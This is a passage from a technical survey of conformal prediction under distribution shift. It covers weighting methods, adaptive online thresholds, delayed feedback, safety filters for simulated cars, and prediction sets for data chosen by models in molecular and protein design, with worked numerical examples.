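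The theorem excludes inputs that could never occur in calibration, because they have no finite weight. *KMM-CP* (2026), a more recent weighting method, relies on the same condition. No method can learn about such inputs from the data alone, as *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) shows for groups missing from calibration. Suppose more than 10% of new patients come from a ward with no calibration data. The calibration records would be the same however long those patients stayed. A method that guarantees 90% coverage whatever the true distribution must therefore give every possible length of stay some minimum chance of being in the prediction set, which makes the average interval infinitely long. If the ward supplies only 5% of patients, finite intervals are possible, but the method may miss all of those patients and still reach 90% overall by covering about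 95% of the others.

### Estimating the weights

Few users know w exactly. They usually estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, which requires no deployment outcomes. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a record an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bounded the cost of errors in the estimate ŵ:

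coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The expectation is over calibration inputs, both sets of weights have mean 1, and the user must fit ŵ on data separate from the calibration set. The weights ŵ are exactly right for an imaginary population in which each input is ŵ(x) times as common as in calibration. The bound's penalty is the total variation distance between that population and the real test population.

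If the hospital expects 40% complex patients and gets 50%, the penalty is 10 percentage points. The actual loss of coverage is probably much smaller. If its sets cover 98% of routine patients and 78% of complex ones, the extra complex patients lower coverage by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. The hospital cannot calculate the penalty from its data, because the formula contains the true w.

Randomised trials are an exception because the investigators set each patient's probability of receiving the treatment. Lei and Candès use weights that depend on this probability to predict how a patient would have fared under the other treatment. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) describes coverage as exact when the probability is known and approximate when it is estimated.

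Language-model prompts are close to the opposite extreme. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated on questions from one subject and tested on another. They used 16 open models of the Llama 2 generation and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. To estimate the weights, they represented each question's meaning as 384 numbers and trained a classifier to tell the two subjects apart.

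When two subjects differ a lot, a new question can outweigh the whole calibration set, and the prediction set then lists all six answers. Lin and colleagues replace the new question's weight with the largest calibration weight. This keeps the sets usable more often, but with a 90% target they still contain every answer if the effective sample size is below 9. The exact guarantee also no longer holds, leaving only a bound like the one Barber and colleagues give for unknown shifts.

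With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some subject pairs for every model, and for several models it missed the target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs below the target, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. Lin and colleagues argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because the pairs with the worst coverage gained the most. That is weak evidence, since enlarging all sets equally would also help most where coverage was lowest. A better test would compare weighting with ordinary conformal prediction at a higher coverage target, chosen to give sets of the same average size.

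### Shifts between groups or labels

Sometimes the shift only changes how common certain groups are, as when some schools in a city contribute more pupils to a study than others. Bhattacharyya and Barber give each calibration case in group k the weight qₖ/nₖ, where qₖ is the group's share in deployment and nₖ its number of calibration cases. They drop the new case's own weight and prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − max qₖ/nₖ,

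where the maximum is over groups with calibration data. For the hospital, the penalty is 0.5/20, or 2.5 points. With 100 equally common schools and ten pupils from each, it is only 0.1 points. The general bound for estimated weights would allow a loss of the order of √(100/1,000), or about 32 points ignoring constants. If the user has to estimate the shares qₖ from m unlabelled deployment cases, the guarantee falls by a further 1/(m + 1), which is one point for 99 cases.

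The penalty depends on the least represented group, and Bhattacharyya and Barber construct an example in which one tiny group causes nearly that much loss. They consider such a case unlikely in practice because it requires the small group's scores to lie right around the threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the version for label shift, in which the weights depend on the true label, to Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas (2021). If the share of deteriorating patients rises from 30% to 60%, each deteriorating calibration patient gets weight 0.6/0.3 = 2 and each stable one gets 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The new patient's label is unknown, so the method calculates a separate threshold for each candidate label, giving the new patient that label's weight.

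A user can estimate the new label shares before seeing any new outcomes. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of deteriorating patients and 10% of stable ones. If it flags 52% of the new patients, the share s of deteriorating patients solves 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.52, so s = 60%. This only works if the two flagging rates are the same among the new patients.

| What shifts | What must stay the same | What the user must know | Guaranteed coverage |
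|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Outcomes for a given input | w(x), up to a constant factor | 1 − α |
| Inputs, with estimated weights | Outcomes for a given input | Enough unlabelled deployment inputs to estimate w | 1 − α − ½ E\|ŵ − w\| |
| Group shares | Inputs and outcomes within each group | Each group's share in deployment | 1 − α − max qₖ/nₖ |
| Label shares | Inputs for a given label | Each label's share in deployment | 1 − α |

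### When the relation itself changes

Every guarantee in the table depends on its second column. In the proof for covariate shift, the density ratio for a whole case, input and outcome together, reduces to w(x) only because the outcome part cancels. If outcomes for a given input change, the correct weight is

w(x) × (density of y given x in deployment) / (density of y given x in calibration),

and nobody can estimate the second factor without outcomes from deployment. The hospital's home-care programme leaves the incoming records unchanged, so every estimated weight is close to 1 and the weighted method returns the old threshold. Coverage is then no better than without weights.

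A study of pancreatic cancer shows how hard it is to diagnose such a failure. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, trained a classifier to distinguish two tumour subtypes from gene activity in one group of patients, and tested its prediction sets on 150 tumours from another. Coverage was 84.7%, against a target of 95%. Weights from a classifier that compared the two patient groups left coverage at 84.7%, and two other conformal procedures gave 78.0% and 85.3%. Yasar and colleagues conclude that the shift between the groups is the main cause of the low coverage.

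The calibration set is at least as plausible a cause. It had 21 tumours, 9 of one subtype and 12 of the other, with a separate threshold for each subtype. At a 95% target, the usual formula sets the thresholds at the 10th smallest of 9 scores and the 13th smallest of 12. Neither exists, so every prediction set would have contained both subtypes. Yasar and colleagues instead used the plain 95% quantile of the scores, which can't exceed the largest score. Without ties, that gives average coverage of at most about 91%, even for new tumours from the original group. The remaining six-point shortfall is within the typical scatter for so few calibration cases.

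With 70 calibration tumours, coverage at the 95% target rose to 93.3%. Yasar and colleagues discount this because 20% of the prediction sets then contained both subtypes or neither, but including both subtypes is a legitimate way to reach a coverage target. Their better evidence for a shift is that the larger calibration set gave only 82.0% coverage at a 90% target.

It is less surprising that the weights made no difference, because a classifier could hardly tell the two patient groups apart using the genes that define the subtypes. It scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the inputs barely differ, the true weights are all close to 1 and weighting has little to correct. Yasar and colleagues also capped the largest weights and estimated them from a different summary of the gene data, so the study is not a clean test of the theorem.

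Coverage recovered after recalibration on 37 labelled tumours from the new group, averaging 98.4% against the 95% target, but about 61% of the prediction sets contained both subtypes or neither. Recalibrating on labelled deployment cases restores coverage even if the relation between input and outcome has changed, because the calibration and test cases are exchangeable again.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) start from such labelled cases. The "unknown shift" in their title is between the old training data and the new population, so the ordinary guarantee applies. But an outdated model's sets can reach 90% coverage on average and still fall short on cases where the model is no longer reliable. To find those cases, Zhou and colleagues use part of the labelled data to train a second model, the audit model,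 to predict whether the old model's answer is right. They use the rest to calibrate sets that draw on both models and tend to be larger where the old model is unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images, 90% from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% from another, with 200 to 2,000 labelled images. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, including ordinary conformal prediction. On images similar to ones the old model often got wrong, ordinary conformal sets fell well short of that, while the audited sets had higher coverage without being much larger on average. Retraining the model instead gave larger sets that hardly distinguished easy images from hard ones. They name the audit model's quality as the main limitation, because that model has to learn from scarce labelled cases that calibration also needs.

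## Adjusting the threshold online, and what long-run coverage leaves out

Recalibrating on labelled deployment cases restores coverage, but someone has to collect those cases and notice when they go out of date. A river forecaster gets a new labelled case every day, because tomorrow's water level shows whether today's prediction set was right. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the next prediction set after a miss and shrinks it slightly after a hit. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, but applies only to average coverage over the long run.

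### The update and its bound

The method replaces the fixed miscoverage level with a working level α(t). After each outcome,

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is still the miss rate the user accepts, err(t) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the step size γ sets how much each outcome affects the update.

Suppose the target coverage is 90%, γ is 0.005 and the forecaster keeps 99 past errors. At a working level of 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. A miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which moves the threshold to the 91st smallest. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss. The prediction set contains every possible answer if the working level is 0 or less, and is empty if the level is 1 or more.

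The next update always raises the working level after a set that contains every answer, because such a set cannot miss, and lowers it after an empty set, which always misses. Since no single update is larger than γ, the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses),

which rearranges to

share of misses − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

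The limits on the working level then give

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT).

With γ = 0.005 and α(1) = 0.10, the deviation is at most 0.905/5, or about 18 percentage points, after 1,000 steps and about 2 points after 10,000.

The 18-point limit applies to overcoverage, which can't exceed 10 points at a 90% target anyway. Undercoverage has a much tighter limit, because the working level starts at 0.10 and can fall only slightly below zero. That limit is 0.105/5, or 2.1 points, after 1,000 steps and 0.2 points after 10,000. However the river behaves, the forecaster will never have more than 21 misses beyond the planned 10%.

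### Useless sets with perfect long-run coverage

The derivation does not establish how good the sets are. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, point out that it uses no property of conformal prediction. It requires only that the method include every possible answer when the working level is 0 or less and return an empty set when the level is 1 or more. Between those levels, the sets can be completely random and the bound still holds.

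An even simpler rule ignores the data. On nine days out of every ten it outputs every possible water level, and on the tenth it outputs an empty set. Its long-run coverage is exactly 90% after every ten days, but none of its forecasts are useful.

Adaptive conformal inference turns into this rule if the step size is large enough. With γ = 10 and a starting level of 0, the first set contains everything, and the hit raises the working level to 1. The next set is empty, and the miss lowers the level to −8. Nine sets containing everything follow, then an empty one, and this cycle of ten repeats. The guarantee limits the deviation from target coverage after 1,000 steps to 0.11 percentage points, far less than with γ = 0.005. Because the long-run bound is tighter even for an impractical step size like this, a user needs some other criterion for choosing γ.

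### Speed against stability

Suppose the river errors follow the exponential distribution from the hospital example and double overnight. The old threshold covers only 68% of days, and restoring 90% coverage requires doubling it. If the forecaster keeps the old errors for reference, the doubled threshold corresponds to a working level of 0.01. The level falls only when sets miss, so lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 at γ = 0.005 takes 0.09/0.005 = 18 more misses than planned.

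A larger step size speeds up the recovery but makes coverage less steady when nothing has changed. The table gives approximate figures for this example. The last column assumes that errors are independent and that the stored record describes them exactly.

| Step size γ | Days for coverage to recover from 68% to 85% | Limit on misses beyond the planned 10% | Standard deviation of coverage without a shift |
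|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 625 | 101 | 0.7 points |
| 0.005 | 125 | 21 | 1.5 points |
| 0.02 | 31 | 6 | 3.0 points |

The extra misses cluster just after the change, when they do the most harm. If the errors later return to normal, the working level climbs back from 0.01 to 0.10, with 18 fewer misses than planned during the recovery. Coverage over the whole episode then averages 90%, even though the extra misses all fell in the difficult period and were offset only in the calm one.

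*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) measures clusters of misses by the largest deviation from the target coverage in any window of 100 or 250 steps. A record of 1,000 days with 100 misses matches a 90% target exactly. If 40 of those misses fall within the same 100 days, coverage in that window is 60%, so the largest deviation is at least 30 points.

Old reference errors can also make the sets infinite. With 99 stored errors, any working level below 0.01 requires the 100th smallest, which does not exist. After the errors double, the working level has to stay near 0.01, so the forecaster would keep switching between finite intervals and intervals that contain every water level. Replacing old errors with recent ones helps, and El Halabi and Brandt use the latest 250 or 500. Another solution is to adjust the threshold itself, in metres, instead of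 the working level. Empty sets are rarer at small step sizes. With γ = 0.005, the working level rises from 0.10 to 1 only after 1,800 hits in a row.

Much of the later work tried to avoid relying on one fixed step size. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) reviews this history. In 2022, Margaux Zaffran and colleagues combined several copies of the method, each with a different step size. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Candès and Ryan Tibshirani used ideas from control engineering to add a correction for accumulated misses and a forecast of future errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Stephen Bates then let the steps shrink over time, so the threshold settles if the data stop changing. Others extended the updates to named groups.

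### Outcomes that arrive late

The basic update needs each outcome before the next prediction. A forecast for the river a week ahead can't be checked for seven days, and if nobody records an outcome, the update can't be computed for that prediction.

El Halabi and Brandt study a version for a fixed delay of τ steps,

α(t+τ) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

For a seven-day forecast, the working level for next Monday depends only on the outcome this Monday. The method therefore splits into seven separate sequences, one for each day of the week. If all seven start at the same level, the long-run limit on surplus misses becomes seven times as large, rising from 21 to 147 when γ = 0.005. Recovery is also slower because each sequence updates only once a week. In the example where errors double, the 125 updates needed to regain 85% coverage would take 125 weeks.

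Much of this penalty comes from the split. The forecaster could instead keep one working level and update it daily with the outcome that has just arrived. When that level reaches zero, the outcomes of six earlier forecasts are still unknown, but even if all six are misses, they can lower the level only a little further. Summing the updates as before then shows that the surplus is at most about 26 misses.

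El Halabi and Brandt also bound the coverage gap at a single time step. They assume that a hidden state, such as a wet or dry regime, drives the data and that the whole process is stationary. Let D be the average change in the ideal working level over the delay, and let L limit how fast the miss rate can change with the working level. Then

average squared gap ≤ L × [(1 + γ)D/γ + γ/2].

The first term is the error from reacting too slowly, and the second is the error from reacting to noise. The best step size for balancing them is γ = √(2D). If L is 1 and the ideal level moves by 0.0001 over a one-day delay, the best step size is about 0.014, and the bound allows a typical gap of 12 percentage points. If the level moves by 0.0007 over a week, the best step size rises to 0.037 and the typical gap to about 20 points. A longer delay therefore requires larger steps, but even with the best step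 size, the guarantee for any particular day is weak.

How much a delay matters also depends on how long past errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the memory of the process, which is the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 0.37. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, the memory is about 20 steps. The correlation is then about 0.60 after a delay of 10 steps and 0.13 after a delay of 40.

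In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less well when only the size of the errors persisted or when the process switched between regimes. They chose the step size for each setting after comparing results across the simulated runs, an advantage a forecaster would not have.

### The cost of a guarantee for every sequence

If the data are i.i.d., ordinary split conformal prediction that adds each new score to its calibration set does better than the online update. Its threshold settles as the data accumulate, whereas a constant step size keeps the online threshold moving. Under the assumptions of the table above, coverage with γ = 0.005 is off target by about 1.2 points on average, and this error does not shrink over time. For the growing calibration set, the Beta law implies an average error of about 0.5 points over the first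 10,000 steps and 0.05 points over the first million.

Gui and colleagues ask how much of this cost is unavoidable for a method that guarantees long-run coverage on every sequence. They require that, after every number of steps T,

|share of misses − α| ≤ κ/T^β,

where a larger β makes the requirement stricter. They then compare the method with an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution of the data and always has exactly 90% coverage. The cost is the expected number of steps at which the outcome falls inside one forecaster's set but outside the other's.

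For i.i.d. data, the lowest cost that any method can guarantee grows like √T if β is at most 1/2, and like T^β if β is larger. Even without a long-run requirement, no method can avoid the √T part, because it has to learn the distribution. The requirement therefore worsens the growth rate only when β exceeds 1/2, where Gui and colleagues find a phase transition.

The transition occurs there because even the ideal forecaster's misses vary by chance. Over 10,000 steps, it misses 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A requirement that allows much larger deviations rarely affects this forecaster. Under a stricter requirement, the method must repeatedly depart from the ideal sets to keep the number of misses closer to 1,000 than chance would. The table uses κ = 0.5.

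| β | Allowed deviation after 10,000 steps | Growth of the lowest possible cost | Growth with adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 315 misses | T^0.5 | T^0.65 |
| 0.5 | 50 misses | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| 0.7 | 8 misses | T^0.7 | T^0.85 |

The last column applies to step sizes that shrink at the rate matching each β. Adaptive conformal inference needs a κ above 1, but this doesn't affect the growth rates. With a constant step size, the method satisfies the requirement for β = 1, where even the lowest possible cost grows in proportion to T.

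A simple method achieves the lowest growth rate. It runs split conformal prediction on all past scores and counts the misses. It outputs every possible answer if another miss would break the upper limit, and an empty set if another hit would break the lower limit. Gui and colleagues compared it with adaptive conformal inference in 500 simulated sequences of 250,000 steps. The simple method accumulated less cost at all three values of β, even though the adaptive method started from the correct threshold.

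These results concern the drawbacks of guarding against a shift when none occurs, and the ranking can reverse after one. Suppose the river errors double after 10,000 ordinary days, with β = 0.5 and no surplus of misses so far. Most scores in the calibration set still predate the shift, so coverage stays near 68% for about 230 days, until the surplus reaches its limit of about 50 misses. From then on, the method must output every possible water level on about two days in three to hold average coverage at 90%, until the calibration set contains enough new scores. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 would return to 85% coverage after about 125 days. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while meeting the long-run requirement.

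The lower limit may not be worth enforcing strictly either, because an empty set is a deliberate miss, and few forecasters would issue one to offset surplus hits. Gui and colleagues show that the growth rate depends on the looser of the two limits, so a forecaster can limit surplus misses strictly and surplus hits loosely and still keep the √T rate.

### Measuring the gap at every step

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, judge online methods by a stricter standard than long-run coverage. At each step they take the probability that the set will contain the truth, given all past data, and measure its distance from the target. The regret is the sum of these distances, so overcoverage on one day cannot cancel undercoverage on another. Low average regret guarantees good long-run coverage, but good long-run coverage does not guarantee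 low average regret. For example, the rule that ignores the data has perfect long-run coverage, but its coverage is 10 points too high on nine days and 90 points too low on the tenth, an average distance of 18 points.

To control regret, Liang and colleagues assume that the data are independent but allow the distribution to change. Their method, DriftOCP, works in rounds that triple in length, starting at 3 steps.

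1. At the start of a round, set the threshold from the scores in the previous round and keep it fixed.
2. After each outcome, look at every stretch of the current round that ends now. Compare the number of hits in it with the number expected at the target coverage, and divide the difference by the square root of the stretch's length.
3. If the result exceeds a limit for any stretch, declare a shift and start again with a round of 3 steps.

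Checking every stretch matters because a month of overcoverage followed by a month of undercoverage can look normal in total.

If the distribution changes abruptly N times, the regret grows like √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. For three changes in 10,000 steps, the average distance is about 2 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under gradual drift the rate is √T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the step-to-step changes in the distribution of scores. If the average error doubles gradually over 10,000 steps, V is about 0.25 and the average distance is about 4 points. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. A second version handles models that keep learning from the stream, as long as a single case has little influence on the fitted model.

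The theorem sets the alarm limit at 24√(log 4s), where s is the step at which the current round began. At a 90% target, this limit is so high that the first alarm could not sound until after step 17,000, even if every set missed. The thresholds would still change from round to round, but a practical detector needs a lower limit, which this theorem doesn't cover. Independence is also a strong assumption for river data, where persistent errors produce runs of misses that could set off a more sensitive alarm without any shift.

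### Budgets for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task through a series of model calls, and the cost of the next call is uncertain. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a gate that predicts how many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) the next action will use. The gate allows the action only if an upper limit on that number fits the remaining budget. Coverage here is the share of actions whose actual token count stays within that upper limit.

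Besanson tested the limits using token counts from public ChatGPT conversations, without running any agents. When calibration and test conversations came from the same mix, a fixed conformal threshold gave coverage within half a percentage point of its target. Besanson then calibrated on 12,714 responses from short conversations and tested on 29,314 from long ones. With a 90% target, the fixed threshold covered 98.8%, so the gate would have rejected work that fit the budget. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.02 brought coverage back to 90.0%.

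That result follows almost entirely from the long-run bound. Over 29,314 steps, with this step size and a starting level of 0.10, the bound guarantees coverage within about 0.2 percentage points of 90% for any data. The experiment confirms that the fixed threshold was too cautious, but it can't show that the adjusted limits were good. It would be more informative to measure how much budget the adjustment freed and whether the overruns were concentrated in certain conversations. The adjustment also raised the share of responses above their limits from 1.2% to 10%. The user asked for that rate, but someone mainly worried about overruns might have preferred the fixed threshold.

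### Safety filters for vehicles

Long-run average coverage is harder to accept when one miss can cause a crash. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) work with simulated cars that navigate by camera images. A neural network estimates a safety value for the next action, and a low value means that a collision may become unavoidable. A filter lets the ordinary controller drive while the value is high enough and otherwise switches to a backup controller.

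Filters of this kind usually switch to the backup controller at a fixed safety value. Huriot and colleagues add a safety margin and adjust it online. After each step, they recompute the safety value from the new image and count a miss if the prediction overestimated safety by more than the margin. Misses widen the margin, so the backup controller takes over sooner.

They tested a simple car with a target miss rate of 20%, both under its training conditions and with random disturbances. They also tested a car with more complex dynamics in the simulated CarGoal environment, using several target miss rates. The table gives average steps per run, out of about 600 for the simple car and 1,000 for CarGoal. "Unsafe" means the network's safety value fell below the required minimum.

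| Test | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, training conditions | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Simple car, random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Simple car, random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Simple car, both disturbances | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| CarGoal, 40% target miss rate | 140.1 | 44.0 | 435.0 | 415.8 |
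| CarGoal, 10% target miss rate | 140.1 | 19.9 | 435.0 | 463.4 |

For the simple car, the adaptive filter used the backup controller more in every test, so a more cautious fixed value might have done as well. CarGoal gives better evidence for adjusting the margin. At the 40% target, the adaptive filter had fewer than a third as many unsafe steps as the fixed filter while using the backup controller slightly less. It also reached slightly more goals per run, 1.32 against 1.16, though both filters reached far fewer than the unfiltered controller, which averaged 5.92.

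The long-run guarantee explains little of this success. A 20% target would permit about 120 misses in 600 steps, but the simple car averaged at most 2.4 unsafe steps. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. With the step size of 0.05 used for the simple car, 80 steps without a miss raise the working level from 0.2 to 1, which removes the margin. In the worst case, about the next 25 predictions could all be overoptimistic before the level reached zero and forced a handover.

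Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee and do not claim that the car is safe at every moment. The guarantee concerns the network's own safety values, which may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Those values also determine which steps count as unsafe in the table. The backup controller comes from the same network, so handing over to it does not guarantee safety either.

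## Models that choose which data they see or label

A model used in drug discovery may decide which molecule a laboratory tests next. Suppose the laboratory measures the activity of some molecules, trains a model on the results, and then makes a molecule that the model rates highly. Each molecule's activity is fixed, but if one early measurement had come out differently, the model would have proposed another molecule. The cases are therefore not exchangeable, because the choice of the last molecule depends on the results for all the others.

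### High predictions select for error

In an invented library of 1,000 untested molecules, true activity is normally distributed around the library average with a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors have the same spread and are independent of the true activity. For a molecule picked at random, an interval of 1.64 on either side of the prediction contains its true activity 90% of the time.

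If the laboratory picks the molecule with the highest prediction, that prediction is on average 4.6 above the library average, but the molecule's true activity is only 2.3 above it. The other half of the predicted advantage is error, and the same interval now contains the true value only about 19% of the time. The model's accuracy across the library has not changed, but a molecule reaches the top of the list partly because it is highly active and partly because the model greatly overestimates its activity. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

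### Correcting for one round of selection

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift. The training molecules are independent draws from one distribution. The data from these molecules then determine a new distribution, from which the laboratory draws its next design. The relation between a molecule and its activity stays fixed.

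The correction requires the probability of each possible choice, so the selection has to be partly random. Fannjiang and colleagues make the probability of choosing a molecule proportional to exp(λ × prediction). With λ = 0, every molecule is equally likely to be chosen. A molecule whose prediction is 0.5 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at λ = 2, and 20 times as likely at λ = 6.

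Ordinary likelihood-ratio weights assume that the deployment distribution does not depend on the cases used for calibration. To allow for this dependence, pool the n measured molecules with the new one, fill in a candidate activity y for the new one, and ask how likely each case is to have been the design. If case i had been the design, the laboratory would have trained its model on all the others. The weight is therefore

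wᵢ ∝ p₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) / p(Xᵢ),

where p is the density of the training molecules and p₋ᵢ is the design density from a model trained on every pooled case except i. The prediction set keeps y if its score is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of all n + 1 scores. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any model that ignores the order of its training data, as long as the training distribution could have produced every possible design.

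Leaving each case out can change the weights a lot. If one molecule's measurement is unusually high, the model might predict 1.4 for it when trained on that measurement and 1.0 otherwise. At λ = 6, training on the measurement would make the molecule's weight about 11 times as large (e^(6 × 0.4)), ignoring normalising constants. In experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues found that ordinary weights, which have no guarantee here, often gave larger sets than necessary. The two methods agreed more closely with more training data or a smaller λ.

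The calculation is slow because every candidate activity value requires n + 1 new models. With 96 molecules and 111 candidate values, it requires 10,767 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian process regression, 97 fits are enough because the predictions change linearly with the candidate value. A laboratory with plenty of data can avoid the repeated fitting by training on one part of the data and calibrating on another. Once the model is fixed, the design no longer depends on the calibration cases, so ordinary weights are valid again.

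Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on fluorescent proteins. Two parent proteins differ at 13 positions, and earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so the true value of every design was known. With 96 to 384 training proteins and a 90% target, coverage on blue fluorescence never exceeded 92.4%, so the sets were not much larger than necessary. But with little data and a high λ, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness in the data set, which made them useless for choosing a protein.

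They tested data splitting on about 8.6 million variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Hardly any sets were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. An infinite set always contains the true value, so the finite sets must have had coverage of about 88% at λ = 7. The researchers suggest using the sets to decide how aggressively to optimise. For red fluorescence, raising λ above 2 kept increasing the predicted brightness but made designs less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of a known parent.

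The method suits a laboratory that generates its training proteins by a known random process and runs its own design algorithm, because the laboratory knows both densities or can simulate them. The selection also needs real randomness. If the algorithm always took the protein with the highest prediction, that protein would have nearly all the weight and its prediction set would normally be infinite.

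### Several rounds, and any joint distribution

If the laboratory adds each result to its data and designs again, the third molecule depends on the second, and the one-round weights no longer describe how the data arose. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that valid weights exist for any joint distribution with a density f. The weight of case i is

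(sum of f over all orderings with case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

This weight is the probability that case i came last, given the pooled cases but not their order, so the coverage argument for ordinary weights still applies. For exchangeable data, every ordering is equally likely and each weight is 1/(n + 1). If only the last case depends on the others, the formula gives the leave-one-out weights.

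The theorem has limited practical use without further structure. Ten cases have 3.6 million orderings and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The user also has to know f, although conformal prediction is attractive mainly because it doesn't require knowing the distribution. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge both obstacles and present exchangeability as a way to make the calculation feasible.

The structure of design problems simplifies the calculation. The probability of each measured activity, given the molecule, appears in every ordering of the data and cancels, leaving the probabilities of choosing each molecule after a given history. The laboratory must know its selection rule to compute these, which is possible if an algorithm makes the choice but not if a chemist vetoes proposals on instinct.

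With 32 initial molecules and five rounds of design, the exact calculation sums over 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or about 52 million, arrangements. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the selection probabilities from the latest d rounds. With d = 2, the number of arrangements falls to 36 × 37 = 1,332. The exact guarantee does not extend to this approximation, which is supported only by experiments.

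In 1,000 simulated repetitions of five design rounds on the fluorescent proteins, the approximation with d = 2 kept coverage at or above the target in every round. Coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with the one-round weights. With a neural network and ten rounds, d = 3 and d = 4 kept coverage on target and gave almost the same results, which suggests that older rounds add little. Some of the intervals were infinite.

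The researchers also tested active learning, in which a model selects the points it is least certain about for labeling. Over 70 rounds on four data sets, only the new method with d = 3 maintained coverage. Adaptive conformal inference did not, which is unsurprising because it guarantees coverage only in the long run. With a step size of 0.005 and a 90% target, its bound allows coverage to be 30 percentage points too low after 70 steps.

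### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

Wider sets are an honest response to aggressive selection, but a laboratory may prefer to make the selection less aggressive. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use calibration data to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, such as proposing a particular molecule. The user starts with a safe policy π₀, whose failure rate is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy π that may fail more often. The method deploys a compromise whose probabilities are proportional to

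min(π(action), β × π₀(action)).

The cap β limits how much more likely the new policy can make an action. In an invented example, a failure is a molecule that the laboratory cannot make, and the failure rate is 2% for familiar molecules, 10% for modified ones and 50% for radically new ones.

| Cap β | Familiar | Modified | Radically new | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or less (safe policy) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5.6% |
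| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 22.0% |
| 12 or more (optimised policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33.2% |

If the laboratory tolerates 20% failures and knows these rates, it can set β to 3.2. It can apply a cap of 3 without retraining the model by drawing molecules from the optimised policy and rejecting three out of four radically new ones.

In practice the failure rates are unknown, so the laboratory has to estimate them by reweighting past proposals. Choosing the largest β that looks safe would bring back the optimizer's curse, because it favours policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low. Conformal policy control therefore calibrates in a cautious order.

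1. Start with a β so small that the capped policy equals the safe one.
2. Weight each past proposal by how likely the capped policy is to make it, compared with the policies that generated the data. Calculate the weighted share of failures, counting the next, unknown proposal as a failure.
3. Raise β step by step, and stop before the first value at which this share exceeds α.

The resulting failure rate is at most

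α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 20% and ε = 0.05, the limit is 24%. Since ε is an average over possible data sets, the laboratory cannot read it off its one calibration set. The guarantee also requires exact weights, which again sum over orderings. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as a single mixture, which is fast but leaves the deployed method without an exact guarantee.

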